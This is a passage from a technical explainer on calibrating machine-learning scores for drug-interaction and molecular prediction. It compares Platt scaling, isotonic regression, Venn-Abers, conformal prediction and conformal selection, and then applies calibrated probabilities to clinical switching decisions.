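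More data fixes the problem with isotonic regression, but Platt scaling stays wrong with any amount of data if the true relationship between scores and probabilities is not S-shaped. Van Calster's minimum of 100 events and 100 non-events for estimating a slope and intercept is a sensible minimum for Platt scaling. The minimum of 200 of each for a flexible curve suits isotonic regression better.

Isotonic regression and Platt scaling with a positive slope b both assume that a higher score never means a lower chance of interacting. If overfitting has made pairs scored 0.99 less likely to interact than pairs scored 0.95, isotonic regression can only give both groups the same probability. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) makes this point about distortions of this kind in general.

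### Temperature scaling and beta calibration

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for image classifiers, has a single parameter. It divides every logit by a temperature T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Temperature scaling needs the least data of all these methods because it estimates only one number. A temperature of 2 would perfectly correct the overconfident model in the earlier tables, which had a calibration slope of 0.5.

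Temperature scaling fails on a model that has learned the wrong prevalence. Correcting this error requires subtracting the same amount from every logit, which temperature scaling can't do because it has no intercept. A logit of 0 divided by any temperature is still 0, so a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. The next table shows the results of both methods on the overestimating model from earlier, using a temperature of 1.76, which gives the lowest cross-entropy.

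| Score | Observed frequency | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.1% | 22% | 1.1% |
| 0.50 | 9% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.90 | 47% | 78% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 93% | 91% |

The result at 0.99 looks acceptable, but the low scores are worse calibrated than before, and the model still predicts far too many interactions in total. Since interaction predictors usually train on balanced data, temperature scaling is a poor default for them unless the team corrects for prevalence separately.

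Beta calibration has three parameters. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) writes it in logits, with s for the original score:

corrected logit = c + a ln s − b ln(1 − s)

Near the top of the scale, ln s is almost 0, so the correction depends mainly on b and c. Near the bottom, it depends mainly on a and c. The map can therefore lower high scores while leaving low ones almost unchanged. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.01 stays at 0.01. When a and b are equal, the formula reduces to Platt scaling on logits.

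The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) says that beta calibration has an advantage over Platt scaling because it can leave a well-calibrated model's scores unchanged. Platt scaling can do this too if its inputs are logits, with the intercept a set to 0 and the slope b set to 1. If its inputs are the scores themselves, no choice of a and b leaves them unchanged, and 0.99 and 0.9999 get almost the same correction because they differ by less than 0.01.

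Beta calibration is also limited by its fixed shape. Plotted in logits, the map is roughly two straight lines that meet at a score of 0.5. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* includes a case where the true relationship bends at a different score, which beta calibration could not fit.

### Venn-Abers predictors

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) responds to evidence that isotonic regression sometimes produces badly calibrated probabilities. Its method returns two probabilities for each new example instead of one. It adds the example to the calibration set with a label of 0, runs isotonic regression and records the example's probability, p₀. It then repeats this with a label of 1 to get p₁.

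When the pair A and B is added to the ten pairs above with a label of 0, it merges with the three interacting pairs at the top, so p₀ is 3/4. With a label of 1, all four pairs have a label of 1, and p₁ is 1. The method therefore reports a range from 0.75 to 1, whereas isotonic regression reported a probability of 1.

The gap between p₀ and p₁ shrinks as calibration data accumulate. If 1,000 calibration pairs had a score of 0.99 and 990 of them interacted, p₀ would be 990/1,001 and p₁ would be 991/1,001, or 0.989 and 0.990. The pharmacist can therefore take a wide gap as a warning that few calibration pairs support the number.

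If all the pairs come independently from the same population, the number computed by adding the new pair to the calibration set with its true label is guaranteed to be perfectly calibrated. The new pair is then just one more member of its group, and the group's value is exactly the share of members that interact. Nobody knows in advance which of the two numbers this is. *CPSign* (Arvidsson McShane, Norinder and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software package for chemistry, describes one of the two as the true probability for the molecule. This overstates the guarantee, which covers the average over many pairs, not each pair.

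A user who needs a single number can merge the two. Vovk and colleagues derive

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

which limits the worst-case extra cross-entropy. For A and B it gives 1/1.25, or 0.80. In general, after an unbroken run of n interacting pairs at the top, the merged value is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A merged probability of 0.99 therefore takes at least 98 interacting calibration pairs, even if none of the top-scoring pairs fails. In the test with 1,000 calibration cases, the merged values had a lower cross-entropy than Platt scaling for all six models.

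Venn-Abers prediction can perform poorly when one class is rare, and Arvidsson McShane and colleagues say it generally needs balanced data or another remedy for the imbalance. Balancing the calibration set would bring back the error that recalibration is meant to remove, so teams that use balancing should apply it only to the training data.

### Which method works best

The largest comparison on drug data is *Comparison Of Scaling Methods To Obtain Calibrated Probabilities Of Activity* (Mervin et al., 2020), which used 40 million compound–target results from AstraZeneca, covering 2,112 targets. Mervin and colleagues recalibrated naive Bayes, support vector machine and random forest models and tested them on random splits and on splits that held out a fifth of the chemical scaffolds, the core structures of molecules. Venn-Abers had the best calibration and the lowest Brier score throughout.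 Platt scaling and isotonic regression sometimes made the probabilities worse, particularly for random forests.

The team also tried adding presumed inactive compounds chosen to look different from the active ones. This improved the Brier score but made the models overconfident, because the added compounds were artificially easy to recognise.

The gap between p₀ and p₁ was widest for compounds that were neither very similar nor very dissimilar to known active ones. The gap is therefore useful for finding doubtful cases, but it doesn't reliably identify novel compounds. It depends on how many calibration compounds have similar scores, so an unfamiliar molecule that scores 0.99 gets the same narrow gap as a familiar one with the same score.

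Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, compared methods on 21 classifiers and a range of ordinary data tables, not interaction data.

| Method | Average change in cross-entropy | Share of cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | 63% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 50% |

Isotonic regression slightly increased the cross-entropy on average. The strongest models, such as CatBoost and TabICL, seldom gained from any recalibration method and often got worse. Part of that decline may come from training the recalibrated models on less data, since some of the training set was held out for calibration.

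Both comparisons favour Venn-Abers, but the choice depends on the model. Platt scaling worked well on the small neural networks that Friesacher and colleagues trained on ChEMBL data. A team can try several methods, as long as it chooses between them on data kept separate from the final test set.

### AlphaFold's interface scores

AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. When it predicts how proteins fit together, it also gives a score between 0 and 1 called ipTM. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026) point out in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* that ipTM was never meant as a probability. Biologists nevertheless often read a high ipTM as a high chance that the predicted interface is right.

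AlphaFold estimates how far each residue (building block) of one protein may be out of place relative to each residue of the other. The score converts each estimated error e into

1 / (1 + (e/d)²)

where d is a distance that depends on the size of the proteins. It averages these values for each residue and keeps the highest average. If every error equalled d, the ipTM would be 0.5. An ipTM of 0.99 means, roughly, errors of a tenth of d, which says nothing directly about how often such predictions are right.

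The team defined a correct prediction using DockQ, which compares a predicted interface with the experimental structure, and three standard thresholds: 0.23 for acceptable, 0.49 for medium and 0.80 for high quality. The chance of passing falls as the threshold rises, so a single ipTM score cannot equal all three probabilities. The team therefore fitted a separate isotonic map for each threshold.

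They tested the maps on two datasets. For antibodies bound to their targets, they fitted the maps to 269,105 predictions for 7,045 complexes and tested them on 62,681 predictions for 1,257 later ones. For protein complexes in general, they used 5,496 predictions for 1,922 complexes in five rounds, and kept all predictions for the same complex on the same side of each split. They then took the maps for general complexes and applied them unchanged to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold Database. The ECEs were:

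| DockQ threshold | Antibodies: raw | Mapped | General: raw | Mapped | Database: raw | Map from general complexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.146 | 0.028 | 0.077 | 0.020 | 0.102 | 0.116 |
| 0.49 | 0.191 | 0.014 | 0.196 | 0.009 | 0.092 | 0.163 |
| 0.80 | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.443 | 0.012 | 0.309 | 0.081 |

Within each of the first two datasets, the maps removed most of the error at every threshold. They also predicted how many of the top-ranked structures would pass, whereas estimates from raw ipTM were badly wrong. The AUC for antibodies changed by no more than 0.001.

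The transferred maps did worse than no correction at the two lower thresholds, where the Brier score also rose, from 0.142 to 0.156 at 0.23 and from 0.146 to 0.187 at 0.49. At 0.80, the transferred map cut the Brier score from 0.212 to 0.112, but raw ipTM was so badly calibrated there that even a poor correction could improve on it. The team saw no comparable failure within a dataset, so a good result on one collection of proteins is weak evidence that a map will work on another.

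Sagadinov and colleagues then fitted new maps to small samples of the 304 database complexes and tested each map on the rest. At the highest threshold, maps fitted to five complexes were much better calibrated than the raw score. At the other two thresholds, fitting to about 30 complexes gave a lower ECE than the raw score, but the Brier score improved more slowly as the samples grew. For antibodies, fitting to 50 labelled predictions helped at every threshold, and the gains levelled off at 500 to 1,000 predictions.

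These low ECEs are encouraging, but they somewhat overstate how well the recalibration works. The team stratified the splits, so each sample had about the same share of successes as the full set. Even a map that gave every complex that share would have a low ECE. A laboratory that measured five complexes of its own could not ensure that its sample was as representative. Matching the average success rate is also much easier than calibrating predictions of 0.99.

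The maps give the probability of a good structure, assuming that the two proteins form a complex. They do not give the probability that the proteins interact, because all 304 complexes have experimental support and the team left out the database benchmark's 367 controls, which were single proteins or pairs that do not bind. To screen thousands of candidate pairs, a laboratory would need a calibration set that includes non-binding pairs and counts them as failures.

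### Recalibrating one part of a combined score

Recalibrating one input to a prediction does not calibrate the final number. Biehn, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *OPLE*, describe a commercial platform that predicts whether a drug candidate will hit any of more than 40 proteins linked to side effects. For each protein, the platform reports a "percentage likelihood" that combines a machine-learning model for that protein with a curve that converts the candidate's similarity to known active compounds into a probability.

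The team recognised that the models' raw outputs were not true probabilities. They tried a sigmoid correction, isotonic regression and a second model that learned how to weigh the two sources. They settled on isotonic regression, followed by Hooper's rule:

joint probability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are now the probabilities from the two sources. The result is never lower than the larger of the two. A compound identical to a known active one gets 0.84 from the similarity curve, so the machine-learning model only has to give 0.94 for the joint figure to reach 0.99. If isotonic regression returns 1 after a short run of actives, the joint figure is 1 whatever the similarity.

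The rule would inflate probabilities even if both inputs were perfectly calibrated. Suppose 10 percent of compounds are active and neither source has any information about a particular compound. Both should give 0.10, but the rule combines them into 0.19. STRING combines its channels in a similar way but first removes the prior probability from each, which avoids this error.

The rule also assumes that the sources are independent, and Biehn and colleagues found signs of overlap. They took the high rank correlation between the two sources as a reason to recalibrate. But isotonic regression preserves the order of the scores, except for ties, so it leaves a rank correlation almost unchanged.

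None of this showed up in the evaluation, because the team chose the method by recall (the share of active compounds found) and by the F1 score, which balances recall with precision. With the chosen method, 82 percent of the models had a recall above 0.8. A rule that can only raise probabilities tends to do well on recall at a fixed cutoff. This may be a reasonable choice for a screening tool that should miss few dangerous compounds, but the paper reports no measure of calibration to support reading the output as a percentage. A simple remedy would be to fit one more calibration map to the combined probability, using compounds that neither source has seen.

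### Pairs that share a score

A common objection to recalibration is that it corrects averages and leaves individual predictions wrong. This is true of every method above, since each one sees only the score, so the subgroup errors described earlier remain. Suppose 100 calibration pairs score 0.99 and 70 of them interact:

| Pairs scored at 0.99 | Number | Interact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both drugs familiar | 60 | 57 | 95% |
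| One drug new | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% |

A perfect recalibration map turns 0.99 into 0.70, which is far too low for the first group and more than twice the correct value for the second. A laboratory that tests all 100 pairs can still use the 70 percent figure to plan its work, but the pharmacist, who is asking about one pair and knows whether A is a new drug, should not rely on it.

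Formal guarantees do not remove this problem. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (Viti and Holler, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Under a marginal guarantee, the corrected probability is probably close to the true frequency for a randomly chosen case, so the guarantee can fail at rare scores such as 0.99. A conditional guarantee covers every corrected value at once, but it still compares cases only by their corrected value, so the 0.70 in the table would satisfy it.

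Their work also indicates how much data is needed to guarantee the accuracy of probabilities near 99 percent. Suppose a team sorts scores into bins and uses the observed frequency in each bin as the corrected probability. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the standard tool, a bin needs about 18,400 independent pairs to put the frequency within one percentage point of the truth with 95 percent confidence. Viti and Holler's bound reduces this to about 960 if the true frequency is 99 percent, because outcomes vary little when nearly all of them are positive.

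A team can give the map more than the score. It could fit separate maps for familiar and new drugs, although each would then need its own calibration pairs, including the 98 or more positives for a Venn-Abers value of 0.99. A cheaper option is to add a term to Platt scaling:

corrected logit = a + bz + dm

where m is the number of new drugs in the pair. In the example, d would be about −3.7 if it were fitted to the pairs at 0.99 alone. Unlike an ordinary map, this one can change the order of the pairs, so it can improve discrimination as well as calibration. It corrects only for differences that the team has thought to include, and each further term needs enough calibration pairs to estimate it.

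## Prediction sets, abstention and error control

A recalibrated model gives every pair a probability, even pairs unlike anything in the calibration set. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of possible labels, which includes both labels when it cannot rule out either. The user first picks a confidence level, such as 90 percent, and the method builds sets that contain the true label at least that often.

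### From a score to a set of labels

The method needs a trained model, a calibration set and a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a label fits a drug pair. If the model gives a pair the score s, a simple choice is 1 − s for the label "interacts" and s for "does not interact". If the model scores drugs A and B at 0.99, the nonconformity is 0.01 for "interacts" and 0.99 for "does not interact".

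In split conformal prediction, the usual version, a team keeps the calibration pairs out of training and computes the nonconformity of each one with its true label. It then tries both labels on the new pair, as Venn-Abers prediction does, and computes a p-value for each:

p = (1 + number of calibration pairs with nonconformity at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration pairs. A low p-value means the label would make the new pair one of the oddest in the collection. The method drops every label with a p-value of ε or less, where ε is 1 minus the confidence level, and returns the rest.

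Suppose there are 199 calibration pairs, of which 150 have a nonconformity of at least 0.01 and 5 have a nonconformity of at least 0.99. For A and B, the p-value is 0.755 (151/200) for "interacts" and 0.03 (6/200) for "does not interact". Another pair, C and D, scores 0.50, and 20 calibration pairs have a nonconformity of at least 0.50, so both p-values for C and D are 0.105 (21/200).

| Confidence | ε | A and B | C and D |
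|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | Interacts | Neither |
| 90% | 0.10 | Interacts | Both |
| 99% | 0.01 | Both | Both |

A pair with a low score would get the remaining possible output, "does not interact". An output of "neither" can mean that the pair is strange, but C and D get it at 80 percent confidence only because the cutoff is strict.

The prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε if the new pair and the calibration pairs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new pair's nonconformity score, computed with its true label, is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. At 99 percent confidence, the method excludes the true label only when this score falls in the top 1 percent, which happens at most 1 percent of the time.

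This argument holds whatever the quality of the model. A badly overconfident network still produces valid sets, but more of them contain both labels. *Synergy conformal prediction applied to large-scale bioactivity datasets and in federated learning* (Norinder, Spjuth and Svensson, 2021) therefore reports both validity, the share of sets that contain the true label, and efficiency, the share that contain exactly one label. *Beyond Heuristics* similarly recommends reporting coverage (another name for validity) and set size alongside accuracy and AUC.

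### Calibrating each class separately

The guarantee is an average over all pairs, so when interactions are rare, a method can meet it while getting most of them wrong.

The class-wise version, called Mondrian conformal prediction, compares the new pair only with calibration pairs from the class being tested, either "interacts" or "does not interact". The guarantee then holds within each class. Ruling out a label at 99 percent confidence requires at least 99 calibration pairs of that class, because the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration pairs in the class.

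Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested conformal prediction sets on 1,975 molecules, about three quarters of which cross the blood–brain barrier. On a random split with a 90 percent target, ordinary conformal sets contained the true label for 93 percent of all molecules but only 79 percent of those that do not cross. On molecules with new scaffolds, class-wise calibration raised coverage of the non-crossing molecules from 87 to 94 percent and increased the average set size from 1.10 to 1.19 labels.

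Class-wise validity also holds under prior shift, because adding or removing interacting pairs does not change how non-interacting pairs compare with one another. A team can therefore use a calibration set with one random pair for each listed pair, provided the pairs within each class resemble those the model will be used on. If the labels come from a database, though, the coverage guarantee applies to whether a pair is listed, not to whether it interacts.

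### Why 99 percent confidence is not a 99 percent probability

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pairs interact and that class-wise validity is exactly 99 percent. The method may drop the true label for 1 of the 100 interacting pairs and for 99 of the 9,900 others. If every pair gets a single label, the results are:

| | Labelled "interacts" | Labelled "does not interact" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 interacting pairs | 99 | 1 |
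| 9,900 non-interacting pairs | 99 | 9,801 |

Half of the 198 positive calls are false, the same share as for a score of 0.99 after balanced training, even though the method's guarantee holds for both classes. With a weaker model, the share of false calls could be higher. If only 20 of the interacting pairs score high enough to rule out "does not interact" and the rest get both labels, 20 of 119 positive calls are correct, or 17 percent.

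A 99 percent confidence level here means that 99 percent of the pairs that do not interact keep that label. But the pharmacist wants to know how many of the pairs labelled "interacts" really do, which also depends on the prevalence. For 99 percent of the positive calls in this example to be right, the method could mislabel only 1 of the 9,900 non-interacting pairs, which requires a confidence level of about 99.99 percent for that class.

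Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, found the same problem in real data on 41,127 compounds tested against HIV, about 3 percent of which were active. Their ordinary conformal sets had almost exactly the promised validity. At 90 percent confidence, about 80 percent of the compounds labelled active were inactive. At 99 percent confidence, more than 35 percent of those labelled active were still inactive, and about 99 percent of all the compounds got both labels.

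### Controlling the errors in a list

Jin and Candès propose conformal selection, which comes closer to what someone reading a list of 0.99 predictions wants. The user sets a limit q on the false discovery rate, the expected share of the selected pairs that do not interact. For each of m candidates, the method computes a p-value for "does not interact":

p = (1 + number of non-interacting calibration pairs with a higher score) / (n + 1)

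It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for testing many hypotheses at once. The procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m, and selects the first k pairs.

The rule makes sense because m × p estimates how many non-interacting candidates score at least as high as a given pair. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 candidates score above some cutoff, as do 5 non-interacting pairs among 9,999 calibration pairs. The lowest-scoring of the 60 candidates has a p-value of 6/10,000, so the estimate is 6 false pairs in a list of 60, which just passes when q is 10 percent.

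A limit of 1 percent is much harder to meet. Even if no non-interacting calibration pair scores above the cutoff, the estimated number of false pairs is still 1, so the list needs at least 100 pairs to pass. If only 100 of the 10,000 candidates interact, the model would have to rank nearly all of them above every non-interacting calibration pair. With ten times as many calibration pairs, a list of 10 could pass.

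This calibration set must have the natural prevalence of interacting pairs, because the formula divides by the total number of calibration pairs. In a balanced set, only half of the pairs are non-interacting instead of 99 percent, so the p-values are about half as large as they should be and the false discovery rate could reach about twice the limit. A variant that uses only the non-interacting calibration pairs avoids this problem, and in the HIV test it found only slightly fewer active compounds.

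The main version gave these average results over 100 random splits, with about 8,200 test compounds in each:

| Limit q | Compounds selected | Share that were inactive | Share of active compounds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.5 | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 64 | 19.6% | 17% |
| 50% | 240 | 49.5% | 41% |

In Jin and Candès's tests, the false discovery rate stayed within the limit every time, but the strictest limit left out 92 percent of the active compounds. They used a small network trained for only three epochs, and a better one would probably find more of them. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) attributes part of the loss to conservative conformal p-values and proposes a procedure that doesn't use them.

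Jin and Candès also tested 30,060 drug-target pairs, again with a random split, and the average false discovery rate stayed within the chosen limit, q. The proportion of false discoveries varied between individual lists, particularly at q = 10 percent, because the guarantee covers only the average over many repetitions. The user also has to fix q beforehand, a restriction that *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) aims to lift.

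Conformal selection gives only a weak guarantee to a pharmacist asking about a single drug pair. Because an empty list counts as having no false discoveries, the guarantee for one pair is only that the method has at most a probability q of selecting it wrongly. If 1 percent of pairs interact and q is 1 percent, half of the pairs selected when tested one at a time could still be false discoveries. Even in a long list, the pairs near the cutoff are less certain than those at the top. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) partly addresses this problem with prediction sets whose coverage holds among the selected cases.

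The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also has to be applied to the whole pool of candidates. In a search for compounds that bind the vitamin D receptor, *Calibrated Weighted Rank Aggregation for Virtual Screening* applies it only to the 1,000 top-ranked molecules, with a false discovery rate limit of 5 percent. If a pool of 100,000 compounds contained no active ones and the p-values followed the ranking, the top 1,000 would all have p-values of about 0.01 or less, and the procedure would select every one. Applied to the whole pool, it would select nothing at least 95 percent of the time.

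### The ChEMBL comparison and its critic

How often conformal prediction leaves a case undecided depends heavily on the confidence level. In *Large scale comparison of QSAR and conformal prediction methods and their applications*, Bosc, Atkinson and colleagues (2019) used ChEMBL data to build class-wise conformal predictors for 550 human proteins. QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship) modelling predicts a compound's activity from its structure. They used random forests throughout and repeated each split 100 times.

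| Confidence | Valid models | Models valid for the smaller class | Both labels | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97.6% | 90% | 1% | 16% |
| 80% | 100% | 97% | 8% | 4% |
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 32% | 0.2% |

For the hERG heart channel, an ordinary random forest correctly classified 83 percent of the active compounds and 81 percent of the inactive ones. At 90 percent confidence, the conformal version reached 92 percent for each class if predictions that included both classes counted as correct. It predicted both classes for 27 percent of the compounds, and counting those predictions as failures lowered the figures to 66 and 65 percent.

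Krstajic (2019), in *Missed opportunities in large scale comparison of QSAR and conformal prediction methods*, objected to counting "both" predictions as correct, since nobody can turn them into correct classifications in practice. He also complained that the comparison generalised from one type of random forest with fixed settings to QSAR as a whole, and that it did not examine how much the choice of calibration compounds affected the results. He wanted to see the accuracy on only the compounds given a single class, and judged the evidence inadequate to support any conclusion.

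Bosc, Atkinson and colleagues (2019) responded the same day in *Reply to “Missed opportunities in large scale comparison of QSAR”*. They said their title followed convention and Krstajic had identified no errors. They conceded that they had split the compounds into training and calibration sets only once per repetition, but expected this to matter very little. They did not defend counting "both" as correct. They invited Krstajic to run the extra analyses on their public data.

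Krstajic was right that counting "both" as correct gives conformal prediction an unfair advantage over a classifier that has to choose one label, although it is the proper way to check validity. His broader verdict goes too far, because the counts of valid models and undecided compounds do not depend on that comparison. The published averages allow a rough estimate of the figure he wanted, the accuracy of single-label predictions. At 90 percent confidence, it was about 92 percent, compared with 81 percent for ordinary random forests on all compounds. Part of that gain comes from skipping the harder compounds.

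The prediction sets were no longer valid for compounds added in the next ChEMBL release. At 80 percent confidence, they contained the true label only about 65 percent of the time. Of the new compounds, 27 percent got neither label, compared with 4 percent in the original test, which suggests that many of the new compounds were unlike the calibration compounds.

### New scaffolds and new drugs

Srivastava and Kassetty isolated this effect by keeping the model and test molecules fixed and changing only the calibration set. They predicted lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, for molecules whose scaffolds appeared nowhere else in the data. For a numerical property, conformal prediction returns an interval instead of a set of labels. With a 90 percent target, coverage was 84.1 percent when they calibrated on held-out molecules with familiar scaffolds and 90.4 percent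 when they calibrated on molecules with new scaffolds.

They also used conformal selection to look for molecules with high lipophilicity. The false discovery rates were:

| Limit q | Calibrated on familiar scaffolds | Calibrated on new scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29.8% | 13.9% |
| 20% | 30.3% | 16.5% |
| 30% | 35.8% | 30.2% |

The rates in the last column are all statistically consistent with the limits, given only 18 repetitions. At the 10 percent limit, two thirds of those repetitions selected nothing and so counted as error-free. The others selected about 13 molecules in total, and roughly 6 of these were false discoveries.

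In *Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Estimation in Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, Rakhshaninejad, Jürgens and colleagues (2025) matched the calibration data to the task from the start. They used 118,036 measured interactions between 2,068 inhibitors and 229 kinases, a family of enzymes. To test on new drugs, they left half of the drugs out of training and divided these at random between calibration and testing. They did the same for new proteins. Pairs that share a drug are not independent, so even a large calibration set is weak evidence if it covers only a few drugs.

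Calibrating separately for each drug and protein worked well when one member of the pair was familiar, but it becomes unstable and can give very wide intervals when each group has few calibration pairs. Clustering by the size of the model's errors gave the narrowest intervals and the most reliable coverage of subgroups, especially on random splits and when both members were new.

A team with no labelled examples of new drugs can reweight the examples it has. Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration case by how common its features are among the new cases, divided by how common they are in the calibration set. This restores the guarantee under covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes but the chance of a positive label for given features does not. The guarantee requires the exact weights, but in practice a team has to estimate them.

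*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) tested several estimates on five molecular datasets. The test set for each dataset was the 15 percent of molecules furthest from its centre. The table gives the average gap between actual and intended coverage, in percentage points, for confidence levels from 50 to 90 percent.

| Dataset | No weights | Logistic regression weights | KMM weights | KMM, answering for half |
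|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES (mutations) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB (blood–brain barrier) | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG (heart channel) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV (antiviral activity) | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Logistic regression, trained to tell calibration molecules from test molecules, made the HIV result worse. Weights estimated this way can be very large for the few calibration molecules that resemble the test set, so the cutoff can depend on a handful of molecules. The team's method, kernel mean matching (KMM), caps the weights and chooses them so that the weighted calibration set resembles the test set overall. The results in the last column look best partly because they exclude the half of the test molecules with the least support in the calibration data. For the remaining half of the blood–brain barrier test molecules,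 coverage was still 21 points off target.

Covariate shift is a more reasonable assumption for laboratory measurements than for database entries. Two drugs with similar chemistry should have similar interactions regardless of when they reached the market, but a database will list fewer interactions for the newer drug.

In label shift, the mix of outcomes changes. Lee, Jadamba and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift*, simulated this with solubility data on 9,982 compounds, and ordinary conformal intervals fell well short of their target coverage. Weighting the calibration compounds by how common their solubility was in the new data improved coverage, but the weighting that improved coverage the most usually gave wider intervals. For a yes-or-no interaction, label shift is the same as prior shift, so class-wise calibration handles it without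 weights.

Conformal intervals can still reach their target coverage on new scaffolds. Badkul and Xie (2025), in *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*, predicted how tightly compounds with new scaffolds bind to proteins, with a target of 90 percent coverage. Their conformal method and the ordinary one both reached 91 percent, while three methods without conformal calibration reached 16, 27 and 64 percent. The ordinary conformal intervals were nearly 11 times as wide as those from MC dropout, which had 16 percent coverage.

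### What abstention selects and what it costs

Abstention means leaving a case undecided, and it appeals largely because people hope a model will abstain on unfamiliar molecules. Srivastava and Kassetty found that their model mostly abstained on other molecules. They measured each molecule's novelty by its distance from the most similar training molecule, and its local label variance by how much the labels of its ten nearest training molecules differed.

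On the lipophilicity data, interval width correlated at 0.31 with local label variance and 0.18 with novelty. On the blood–brain barrier data, the abstention score correlated at 0.53 with local label variance and 0.16 with novelty. After the team controlled for local label variance, the correlations with novelty fell to 0.07 and 0.05. The conformal step did not affect the lipophilicity ranking, because it widens every interval by the same amount.

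The two measures are hard to separate, since novel molecules have less similar neighbours, whose labels vary more. The study also covers only one kind of model and two properties. Still, a pharmacist should not assume that a single label for A and B means the model's training data included similar drugs.

Abstention did not help find good molecules either. With a budget of 124 tests, choosing the molecules with the highest predictions gave 61.5 percent hits, compared with 21.8 percent among all test molecules. First discarding the 20 percent of molecules with the widest intervals lowered this to 59.1 percent. Discarding the most novel 20 percent made no clear difference, although removing novel molecules seemed to help with the smallest budgets.

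In Bosc's data on newer compounds, the conformal predictors left 703 inactive and 904 active compounds undecided at 80 percent confidence. The ordinary random forests classified 79 percent of those inactive compounds correctly and 45 percent of the active ones. Abstaining therefore avoided about 645 wrong answers and gave up about 962 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least one and a half times as much harm as a right one does good.

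That ratio depends on the use. A laboratory choosing a few compounds for expensive experiments can ignore the undecided ones, and missing some active compounds may do little harm. A hospital that checks prescriptions cannot treat an undecided drug pair as safe. If 32 percent of 10,000 pairs were undecided, someone would have to look up 3,200 of them, and the lookup would often find nothing if one of the drugs is new.

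Abstaining also discards information that a calibrated probability would keep. Two drug pairs can get the same prediction set, containing both "interacting" and "not interacting", when one has a 2 percent chance of interacting and the other a 60 percent chance. A pharmacist might reasonably treat those pairs differently.

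## Using calibrated probabilities in clinical decisions

A pharmacist who knows the true probability that drugs A and B interact still has to decide whether to replace one of them. Replacing a drug protects the patient if the interaction is real, but deprives them of a suitable treatment if it is not. The probability needed to justify a switch depends on how harmful each mistake would be, so the right decision can differ between two patients even when the probability is the same.

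### Where to set the threshold

Write p for the probability of a clinically significant interaction, which is the event that matters to a prescriber. Let S be the harm of a needless switch and M the harm of missing a real interaction, each compared with the right choice for that patient. Switching has an expected harm of (1 − p) × S, and keeping both drugs has an expected harm of p × M. Switching is better when p is above

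threshold = S / (S + M)

If A is an antibiotic with several good alternatives, and a missed interaction would be nine times as harmful as a needless switch, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If A is instead a cancer drug that is working and has no close substitute, so that a needless switch is nine times as harmful as a missed interaction, the threshold is 90 percent. The table gives the expected harms in each case, counting the less harmful mistake as 1.

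| Probability of interaction | Antibiotic: switch | Antibiotic: keep | Cancer drug: switch | Cancer drug: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (claimed) | 0.01 | 8.91 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 50% (true) | 0.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 |

The pharmacist should switch the antibiotic whether the probability is 99 percent or 50 percent, so the inflated score doesn't change the decision. For the cancer drug, the pharmacist should switch at 99 percent but not at 50 percent, the true probability. A pharmacist who believes the score will therefore switch the cancer drug, with an expected harm of 4.5, compared with 0.5 for keeping it.

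An error in a probability changes the decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold. With a threshold of 10 percent, the errors that change decisions occur at scores well below 0.99. If a model trained on balanced data is used where 1 percent of pairs interact, a true probability of 10 percent appears as a score of 0.92. Every pair scored between 0.10 and 0.92 would then lead to a switch that the true probability does not justify.

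Prescribers often have a third option, which is to keep both drugs and monitor the patient. In the antibiotic example, suppose regular blood tests have a harm of 0.2 and catch four in five interactions before they cause injury. The best choice is then to do nothing below about 3 percent, monitor between 3 and 29 percent, and switch above 29 percent. Having more options creates more thresholds at which a miscalibrated score can lead to the wrong choice.

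Nobody can measure S and M precisely, and two patients may reasonably weigh them differently. This is a reason to give the prescriber a calibrated probability instead of a yes-or-no answer, which has somebody else's threshold built in.

### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how much good a model does when people act on its predictions at a given threshold t. As van den Goorbergh and colleagues define it,

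net benefit = (TP − FP × t/(1 − t)) / N

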